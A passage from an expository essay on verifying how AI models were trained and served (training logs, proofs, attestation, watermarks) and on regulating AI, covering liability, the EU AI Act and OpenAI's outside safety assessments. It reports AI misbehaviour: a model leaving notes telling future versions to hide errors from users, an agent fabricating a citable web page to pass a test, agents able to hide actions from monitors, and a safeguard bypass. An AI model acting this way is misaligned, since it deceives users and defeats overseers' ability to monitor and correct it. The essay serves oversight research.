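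The main burden on the developer is storing the checkpoints. At 10 gigabytes each, 1,000 checkpoints would take up 10 terabytes. *SciCheck* notes that researchers later found ways to construct logs that pass the check with less work than honest training.

### Why honest results don't match exactly

The tolerance ε allows for the rounding differences that even honest re-runs produce. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

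Graphics chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, and different chips group the numbers differently. An auditor who repeats a calculation may therefore get a result that doesn't match bit for bit, even if the original was done honestly. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that this can happen in both training and ordinary use. During training the differences can also build up, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

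If the verifier sets ε too low, she will reject honest logs, but if she sets it too high, she may accept small falsifications, including the substitute batches that can hide a failure to delete a record. Thudi and colleagues therefore take a successful re-run to show only that a log is plausible.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the need for a tolerance by writing software that makes different kinds of processor add numbers in the same order, round them the same way and generate the same pseudorandom numbers. They used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. An ordinary computer can repeat one step of the training and get exactly the same result as the company's cluster.

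Gensyn published the training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Training on about 400 billion tokens at 4.7 million per step took roughly 85,000 steps. That is far too many for one home computer to check, so Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few. Until they have checked every step, a bad one could go undetected.

Gensyn reports that training this way cost about five times as much as training with optimised standard software. Donaghy and colleagues also describe their library of operations as proprietary, so an auditor who uses it relies on Gensyn's own code to check the company's work.

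### Proving what data went into a model

Jia and colleagues wanted to stop forgers who use less computation than honest training would take. That is enough to expose someone who stole a model, but a developer who used forbidden data has already done the training and may be willing to use more computation to hide it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore set a stricter goal, which they call *proof-of-training-data*. The verifier should be able to catch any computationally feasible forgery, even one that takes more computation than honest training.

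The scheme hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to set both the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one record produces an unrelated order. The developer has to fix each record before knowing when the model will see it or what the parameters will be at that point, so he can't design a record to push them in a convenient direction at a chosen moment. He also can't easily swap in a false dataset afterwards, because the order it produces wouldn't fit the checkpoints.

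A language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, then partly forgets it. The verifier can use this to test whether the training records fit the checkpoints. She takes a small sample of the records and checks whether the improvement appears at the right checkpoint, which requires running the model but not retraining it. With 1% of the records, the new tests used about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and other models with up to a billion.

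The tests can expose a developer who claims to have used data he skipped, or who splices two training runs together. They can't reveal data he left out of the log, because the verifier doesn't know which records to test for. She would discover the omission if she happened to re-run the affected segment. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, so the scheme can't yet find small backdoors or copyright violations.

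It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of the data during training, so nobody can hash that data in advance. This is a large omission because reinforcement learning shapes much of how current models behave.

The verifier also has to see the data, the code and the parameters, which many developers would refuse to hand over. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running segments in a data centre that both sides trust.

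Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the checking to the developer's own machines. At each step, their software records short fingerprints of the parameters, the data and the training algorithm's internal state. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so nobody can remove a step from the middle without breaking the chain. It also immediately replays a random 1% of the steps. Anyone can check the finished chain with little compute and without retraining the model.

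For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system almost always caught undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. Those tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being replayed, the system has a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsifies 300 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one who falsifies a single step.

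This convenience depends on the program that signs the records. It runs on the developer's machine with its code deliberately scrambled, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour or extract its workings. A developer who could do either could sign a false history. Liu and Sharma say a cryptographic proof of the program's execution could replace this assumption, but they used the scrambled program because it is faster.

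### Checking a single answer

A customer who pays for answers from a large model may want to know that the provider hasn't quietly switched to a smaller one. She has three main ways to check:

| Method | What the provider commits to | What the customer checks | What the check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A hash of the parameters | A mathematical proof that comes with the answer | The model with those parameters gives this answer to this input |
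| Hardware attestation | A hash of the program and parameters | A signature from the chip | The chip loaded that program and those parameters |
| Re-execution | Records of prompts, answers and random picks | Her own or an auditor's re-runs of a sample | The sampled answers are consistent with the stated model |

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider writes the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and proves that they hold for the parameters that match the published hash, without showing the customer those parameters.

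Like other certificates, the proof lets her check the calculation without repeating it. A simpler test shows how this is possible. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that *A* times *B* is *C*. The checker picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and tests whether

> *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

If each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns, multiplying *A* by *B* the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while the test takes three million. A wrong *C* fails the test at least half the time, so its chance of passing with all of 20 random lists is below one in a million. The checker sees the matrices, so this test isn't zero-knowledge. Hiding them takes the prover a great deal of extra work.

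That work limits how large the models can be. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that proves each update of a training run in under a second for a model with 10 million parameters, about 1/200 the size of the largest model they trained themselves. *OVIG* (2026), another proposal for checking training, finds that current cryptographic proofs require a lot of computation and are difficult to use for routine training of large models. Proving one answer takes less computation than proving a whole training run, but the model has to run again for every token of the answer.

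The provider also has to commit to the random picks in advance. Otherwise it could generate 1,000 answers, choose the one it likes and supply a valid proof for that answer.

*Attestation* relies on a chip with a protected area that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the program and parameters loaded there and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the provider published. For a large model, this is much more practical than a cryptographic proof because the chip runs the model normally.

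She then has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. An attacker might infer secrets from a *side channel*, such as how long operations take. *OVIG* cites recent evidence that AI systems running on protected hardware still face such risks, and calls attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary".

Re-execution requires the auditor to have the model, but not special chips or new mathematics. She can run the model over the recorded answer and check that it gives each recorded word about the expected probability. Generating a new answer and comparing the two texts is less reliable. If two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference may change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then be quite different. Re-running 1% of the answers adds about 1% to the total computation. Such sampling works well against a provider who routinely substitutes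 a cheaper model, but would probably miss one who tampered with a single important answer.

### Signed labels and watermarks

Someone who finds a picture or an article online may not know which model to ask about, but the file can carry a *provenance record*. The best-known standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Under this standard, the camera, editing program or AI tool attaches a *manifest*, which contains a hash of the content, a signature, and statements about where the content came from and how it has changed.

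Checking a manifest takes little work. If the signature and hash are valid, the holder of the key made the manifest's statements about exactly this content. Valid checks don't show that the statements are true, because a dishonest toolmaker can sign false ones.

A manifest is also easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture but not the manifest, and some websites strip manifests from uploaded files. The viewer then can't tell whether the picture ever had one. This makes a missing label weaker evidence of how a picture was made, even where the law requires labels on AI-generated content.

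A *watermark* is part of the content itself. For text, the software uses a secret key at each position to divide the possible next words into a favoured half and the rest, and it picks favoured words slightly more often. An ordinary 100-word text would contain about 50 favoured words, and only about one in 25,000 such texts would contain 70 or more by chance. Ten words are too few to detect a watermark reliably, because seven or more would be favoured by chance 17% of the time.

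A text watermark is a pattern in the words themselves, so it survives copying and pasting. Rewriting the text can remove it, and many models add no watermark, so its absence doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Detecting a watermark shows only that the text probably came from a system with the key the detector checks for, not what prompt, training data or reasoning produced it.

### Recording a computation in the wording

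A watermark normally carries the same information however the model reached its answer. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, tried to make the answer's wording depend on an intermediate step of the calculation.

He trained small networks on an arithmetic task with four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. A network first calculates *z*<sub>2</sub>, the remainder when *a* + *b* + *c* is divided by 16. It then calculates *z*<sub>3</sub>, the remainder when 5*z*<sub>2</sub> + *d* is divided by 16, and its answer is the remainder when *z*<sub>3</sub> is divided by 8. Belay ran each problem twice, the second time adding 8 to *z*<sub>2</sub> partway through (and subtracting 16 if the result was too large). For the numbers 1, 1, 2 and 1:

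| Run | *z*<sub>2</sub> | *z*<sub>3</sub> | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Altered | 12 | 13 | 5 |

The two runs reach the same answer through different histories. Trusted software recorded *z*<sub>2</sub> and protected the record with a secret key. The recorded value then determined which synonyms to favour in short reports about the calculation. The reports gave the same numbers in both runs, so a detector had to work out *z*<sub>2</sub> from the choice of synonyms. It succeeded for both runs in all 256 pairs of final tests for each of two network designs.

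Belay had built the networks so that every answer had to pass through *z*<sub>2</sub>. He also trained three networks on the answers alone, without this restriction. All three solved the task perfectly. He searched one of them for *z*<sub>2</sub> with simple probes at 20 places, and the best probe was right only 23.8% of the time, though the network may have held *z*<sub>2</sub> in another form. Nobody has yet found a comparable step to record in a large language model. A useful one would be, for example, whether the model detected that a test was wrong.

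The wording is also only as reliable as the software that sets it, because someone who controls the recorder and the keys could give any answer any pattern. Belay accepts this, and says that a separate protected record would be simpler and stronger wherever somebody can store one. The wording has the advantage of staying with the text when a separate record gets lost, although he has not tested whether it survives paraphrasing.

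### Did the cited sources shape the answer?

Many AI systems look up documents before answering and then cite some of them. A reader can check whether a cited document supports the answer, but this doesn't tell her whether the model relied on it. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, separate the two questions. They remove one document at a time, generate the answer again and calculate

> influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations.

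Each change runs from 0, if nothing differs, to 1, if the two versions have nothing in common.

In Faizan and Alharthi's main example, the system had ten documents and had to say whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered yes and cited the right two documents. But by their measure, seven documents it didn't cite were influential, and one of the two it cited was not. They suggest that documents about other American film-makers may have made the answer more stable.

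The example is weak evidence for this. The threshold for calling a document influential is normally the median score within the example, which flags about half the documents whether the effects are large or small. Here the average score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the cited document with "weak" influence must have scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any document changed most of the wording, and the measure counts rewording as influence even if the answer is still yes.

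Faizan and Alharthi also switched off this test in their full run of 7,405 questions because it would have required 11 answers per question. So they have no estimate of how often the citations fail to match what influenced the answer.

Removing documents can also understate their influence. If two documents contain the same fact, the model can still learn it when either one is removed, so neither appears to matter. A document might raise the probability of a word from 60% to 90% without changing the answer, because the word was already the most likely choice.

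The underlying question is still a good one, but an outsider can't answer it from a citation list. Someone who can re-run the system with the same documents could compare the conclusions instead of the wording, and remove documents in groups to account for duplicates.

### When the log is true but something is missing

Even an exact replay covers only the run that the developer disclosed. A developer could log every step of that run, then train the model a little more on undisclosed data before releasing it, and the log would still be valid. To detect this, the verifier has to compare the hash of the final logged checkpoint with the hash of the deployed model, which attestation could provide. A *model card*, the document in which developers describe a model's training and intended use, can't replace this check because it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one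 it describes (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*).

Other omissions leave no trace in the released model's parameters. A developer might promise not to train a dangerous model, show the verifier a complete log for a harmless one and train the dangerous one elsewhere in the same data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of their memory, or a hash of it, ideally signed. Inspectors could then check whether the disclosed training accounts for the snapshots. This would make it harder to hide undisclosed work on those chips, but it would not help inspectors detect work on undeclared chips.

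A complete log can also describe a bad procedure. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove a model's biases, although it lets an auditor see the data that might have caused them. Seeing the data isn't always enough. If a model is trained on numbers written by an owl-loving teacher model, an auditor could replay every training step and match every hash without learning anything about owls, unless the log also recorded which model wrote the numbers.

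## Who is answerable when the rule concerns process or results?

A verified training log shows what a developer did, but what the law required of her determines whether she was allowed to do it and who pays if it causes harm. Regulators of factories, kitchens and chemical plants had to choose between rules about process and rules about results long before AI developers did.

### Standards for performance, methods and management

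Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sorts rules by the stage of production at which they intervene. A *performance standard* limits the result, such as the amount of lead a factory may release into a river. A *technology standard* prescribes a method, such as a particular filter. A *management standard* requires the company to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and keep records of how it follows the plan. Under management standards, many food producers must find the steps at which food could become contaminated, set a limit for each (such as a minimum cooking temperature) and record that they kept to it.

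Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right choice depends on whether the regulator can measure the result and how similar the companies are:

| | Similar companies | Varied companies |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator can measure the result | Performance standard or prescribed method | Performance standard |
| Regulator cannot measure the result | Prescribed method | Management standard |

A regulator can check mathematical proofs, so a performance standard would suit an AI system that writes them. Nobody can yet measure whether a new model would secretly work against its developer, and the few companies that build such models use different methods and change them often. This suggests using management standards for that risk.

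The choice also affects who answers for a failure. Under a performance standard, the factory is in breach if the river contains too much lead, however careful its managers were. If the regulator prescribed the filter and the factory installed it properly, the regulator has to explain why the river is still polluted. Under a management standard, the factory answers for planning badly or ignoring its plan, but it may have a good defence if it planned well and was unlucky.

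### Showing that everyone faced the same rule

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues proposed *procedural regularity*, which requires a decision-maker to show that it fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. The decision-maker doesn't have to publish the rule, which might contain trade secrets or help people cheat.

Suppose a bank decides loan applications with a secret formula. Before taking any applications, it publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the formula without revealing it. It makes a similar commitment to each applicant's data. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed formula, applied to the committed data, gives that result. A court can later order the bank to reveal the formula, and can then check that it matches the commitment.

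Publishing the formula wouldn't achieve this by itself, because the bank could use a different one. A bad formula can also satisfy procedural regularity. For example, a bank could refuse everyone born on a Tuesday, as long as it made no exceptions.

### One loan refusal under both kinds of rule

Farah, an invented applicant, asks an American bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank uses a scoring model bought from a developer and lends to anyone who scores at least 620. Farah scores 605. She is Muslim and suspects that this is why the bank refused her. The model has no information about religion, but it uses postcodes, and most of the city's Muslims live in three of them. If Farah had lived elsewhere in the city, with the same income and repayment record, she would have scored 630.

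American discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of claim. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as religion. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and lending law differs from employment law, so suppose Farah lives somewhere that allows both claims.

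Disparate treatment concerns how the refusal came about. The bank could send the same letter to two people and have a lawful reason for refusing only one of them. If an auditor changes Farah's religion and runs the model again, the score will still be 605, because the model never had that information. This shows that the model didn't use her religion directly, but it doesn't clear the bank if a manager included postcodes in order to keep Muslims out. Evidence of that intent would be in emails and meeting notes from before Farah applied.

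To show disparate impact, Farah's lawyers need the results for all applicants. The bank approved 400 of 1,000 Muslim applicants (40%) and 2,800 of 4,000 others (70%). The lower rate is 57% of the higher one, and American employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The bank replies that postcodes help it predict who will repay. Farah's lawyers then produce a model without postcodes that predicts repayment equally well and approves 60% of Muslim applicants and 70% of others, which raises the ratio to 86%.

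Only Farah and the bank have to prove anything in court, but both depend on evidence from the developer and the auditor:

| | Did religion cause the refusal? (disparate treatment) | Does the scoring rule disadvantage Muslims unjustifiably? (disparate impact) |
|---|---|---|
| Farah | Her religion was a reason, shown by an email or by a non-Muslim with a matching file who got a loan | The scoring rule causes the gap, and a fairer rule would serve the bank as well |
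| Developer | Which data went into the model, and why it uses postcodes | How scores and errors differ between groups, and which alternatives it tested |
| Bank | It had a lawful reason and applied it to others in the same way | Using postcodes serves a genuine business need |
| Auditor | The model in use is the documented one, and nobody altered the records | The figures cover all applicants, and the alternative model performs as claimed |

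A proof of procedural regularity would help the bank answer the suspicion that a clerk overrode the formula for Farah. It wouldn't rule out that the formula used religion unless the bank also proved that religion wasn't an input. It also wouldn't explain the gap between 40% and 70%.

Equal totals wouldn't settle the matter either, since the bank could refuse Farah because of her religion and approve another Muslim to keep its figures level. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar "bottom line" defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a case about a promotion test that disadvantaged Black employees. The employer had promoted enough other Black employees to balance the totals, but the Court held that this didn't excuse the test.

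### What the EU AI Act requires

If Farah lived in the European Union, the model would count as "high-risk" under the AI Act, because it assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act divides the duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the bank, which it calls the deployer. Some concern process and others concern results:

| Duty | Who has to act | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
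| Technical documentation | Developer | Process: how it designed, trained and tested the system |
| Logging | Developer builds it in; both keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months | Process: what happened while the system was running |
| Quality management | Developer | Process: how it plans, tests, corrects faults and assigns responsibility |
| Accuracy | Developer | Result: how well the system performs |
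| Marking of generated content | Developer of the generative system | Both: a visible property of the output, required because of its origin |

The Act's accuracy duty is a weaker performance standard than it may appear, because it requires an "appropriate" level without giving a number. The developer has to state the level in its instructions. If the developer states 90% and the model achieves 75%, the bank can hold the developer to the stated figure. But if the developer states 75%, someone has to argue that this level is inappropriate for lending.

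The marking duty combines a rule about process with a rule about results. Software can check whether a picture carries a machine-readable mark. But only an AI system's picture needs one, even if a camera produced an identical picture, so an inspector who finds no mark still has to find out where the picture came from.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed most of these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. The marking duty kept its original start date of 2 August 2026 for new systems, with a short extension for those already on the market.

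Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which work largely as management standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one response to these duties. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the law's computing thresholds. A regulator can hold OpenAI to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the Preparedness Framework may contain stricter promises that only OpenAI can enforce.

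### Safety cases for training

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The company has to make the argument, and its critics can then challenge specific steps.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

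Several of the guidelines summarised in The Indian Express prescribe a method. One, for example, is that automated graders should not be given a model's reasoning, which had happened by accident at both OpenAI and Anthropic. An auditor would need the graders' actual inputs to check compliance.

Developers should also keep transcripts in write-once storage, where saved files can't be changed, so that neither an agent nor an embarrassed employee could alter the record of an incident. But, like any log, the transcript contains only what the software recorded.

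Other guidelines are closer to performance standards for the safeguards. OpenAI recommends that monitors miss few misaligned actions, and that developers be required to stop if a model recognises that it is being tested more often than a set limit. Both standards are testable, although the published summary gives no numbers.

The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before its public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

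OpenAI also uses software to require safety cases for some research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room, which gives each research job an identification number. The software that runs the models checks with Control Room before producing any output for that job. Jobs that involve agents must be linked to an approved safety case. If a monitor triggers a stop, the job's output ends within 35 seconds, and if Control Room itself fails, all jobs stop. This makes it harder to start risky work without an approved safety case, but an approved case can still rest on a weak argument.

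### Apollo's four claims

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls *subversion*.

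Apollo will assess four claims, which Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes from its announcement. They need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How the assessors could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training history: the data, the attempts and the rewards they earned | Training rewarded subversion in attempts that they didn't examine |
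| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | Behaviour when experts try to provoke it | The model recognised the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of everything the models did at OpenAI | Nobody logged or noticed an attempt |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Monitors' performance on known cases of subversion | Real cases look different from the known ones |

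The claim about training is a history specification. A model could pass every behavioural test even though some of its training rewarded subversion. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. To tell whether training encouraged the notes, Apollo needs to know not only their content but also whether attempts with such notes earned higher rewards than similar attempts without them. UA.News reports that Apollo will receive the rewards and any available reasoning, and will be able to question versions of the model saved at different points in training.

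The claim about internal use covers a definite set of events, so a complete log could in principle settle it. In practice, people can't read the whole log. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators from METR and Redwood Research had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

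Apollo will therefore depend partly on monitors, which are useful only if the claim about detectability is true. If the monitors would miss most attempts, the absence of alarms is weak evidence that no attempts occurred.

### The terms of the assessments

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to that of an employee. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI has to approve each team member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce isn't taking payment, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

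OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, although outsiders have no other way to learn about them. The board's safety committee will receive the full report, so it will have to answer for what it does with the findings.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but it can remove the evidence behind a finding if that evidence is confidential.

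An earlier pilot shows why readers might want more. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to a Reuters report published by CNA. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

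The same thing had happened in April, when the UK's AI Security Institute spent six hours finding a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked for all the harmful requests it tried. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported. In both cases, an outsider showed that a safeguard had failed, but only OpenAI said it had been fixed.

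Critics want broader access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. This reply has some merit, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also reports that assessors design their studies differently, which makes the results hard to compare. But a lack of standards doesn't explain why the agreements give less access than Altman had promised.

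Mowshowitz makes a more important criticism, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A management standard can't work unless somebody checks this. Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, which could fill the gap if auditors compare what a company did with what it promised, rather than only confirming that it put the promises in writing.

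### Paperwork and late remedies

A company can satisfy a badly enforced management standard by producing documents. It can write a safety case that nobody challenges, or choose commitments that it can hardly fail to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to find out what each framework commits its company to do. The content of these commitments matters more as legislators build the frameworks into reporting requirements, because an auditor can't find a company in breach of a commitment that is too vague.

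Evidence from pollution regulation suggests that requiring organisations to plan can improve results. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied about 31,000 American manufacturing plants. Fourteen states had required plants to plan how they would reduce pollution, without requiring any particular reduction. Plants under these rules cut their toxic releases by more than others did. But Bennear could use the pounds of chemicals that each plant reported, and nobody has a comparable measure of subversion.

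Regulators can reduce the risk of empty paperwork by testing whether the process works. For example, an auditor could plant 100 simulated escape attempts in a developer's training runs without warning the monitoring team. If the team catches only 60, its written procedure is inadequate, however thorough it looks. This test applies a performance standard to the safeguard without waiting for a real escape.

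Rules about results may take effect only after someone has been hurt. California sued OpenAI in November, months after the Hugging Face attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The suit may still compensate people and change the company's behaviour.

The usual reply is that the prospect of paying for harm makes companies careful beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell explained why this may fail when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million. A $300 million precaution that removed the risk would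 therefore cost the company more than it saved, even though it would prevent $1 billion of expected damage.

A regulator can also apply a result rule before release by requiring a system to pass tests. This works for harms that the tests measure. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to name lakes above a certain size and cite a web page. It found the right lakes but had no page to cite, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. A test that checked only for the right names and a working citation would have passed the agent.

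### Does responsibility require a full record?

Several companies' systems often work together, which makes it harder to decide who should be liable for harm. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that nobody can assign responsibility in such cases without a detailed record of how each component contributed. They focus on harms that arise from combining components that each passed their own safety review.

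They define the *causal contribution* of a party *p* to a harm as

> κ = Pr[harm given what happened] − Pr[harm if *p*'s relevant decisions are removed].

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. A party that didn't know is still responsible if a reasonable company in its position would have known. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions, such as regulators or certifiers, that could have closed the gap and didn't. The shares add up to 1.

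Suppose Farah's bank replaces its model with agents from two companies. One collects information about applicants, and the other scores them. Farah's chance of refusal was 90%. It would have been 30% if the collecting company hadn't passed on her postcode, and 70% if the scoring company had tested its agent for bias. κ is therefore 0.6 for the collector and 0.2 for the scorer, so the collector bears three times as much responsibility.

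The definitions don't determine how much responsibility belongs to institutions. Shares of 75% and 25% satisfy the definitions and leave nothing for institutions, but so do shares of 37.5% and 12.5%, which leave half. Somebody has to decide the institutions' share before the formula can divide the rest, and logs don't contain that decision.

The formula also fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. Suppose one company supplies Farah's postcode and another her surname, and either would have been enough for a refusal. Removing one company's decision would still leave the refusal in place, so κ is 0 for both and the formula assigns neither any responsibility. Courts have long dealt with the similar problem of two fires that merge and burn down a house, and can hold both people who started them liable. A detailed record would help a court here by showing that both companies supplied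 a proxy for religion.

Hu and colleagues also tested monitors that estimate the risk of failure from the early part of an agent's run. The monitors did much better than chance on four benchmarks. When an agent on a web-browsing test typed a badly chosen search query, typically a quarter of the way through the run, its estimated risk of failure was 51%. Hu and colleagues treat this as evidence against the search tool's developer, for not specifying what the tool should retrieve.

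But the monitor predicts failure without identifying the cause. Hard tasks might lead to both odd queries and failures, and then a better search tool would do little to prevent the failures. To estimate κ, the researchers would have to replace the query, rerun the rest of the task many times and compare the failure rates. The early warning is still useful to an operator who wants to stop a run before it does damage.

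Hu and colleagues anticipate the objection that detailed records cost money and favour large companies. They reply that lack of trust limits the use of agents more than lack of capability does, so records would speed up adoption. This may be true for banks and hospitals, but it doesn't show that every deployment needs the same level of detail.

Their central claim, that explicit provenance is a necessary condition for responsibility, is too strong. They concede that the responsible parties can always be identified without it, from a list of who supplied which component. Courts can also make someone pay without working out exactly who caused what. An employer, for instance, is often liable for harm that an employee causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

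The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes this approach to defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a refused loan. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company withholds relevant evidence that the court ordered it to disclose. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. To divide the compensation among themselves, the companies may well need the detailed record that Hu and colleagues describe.
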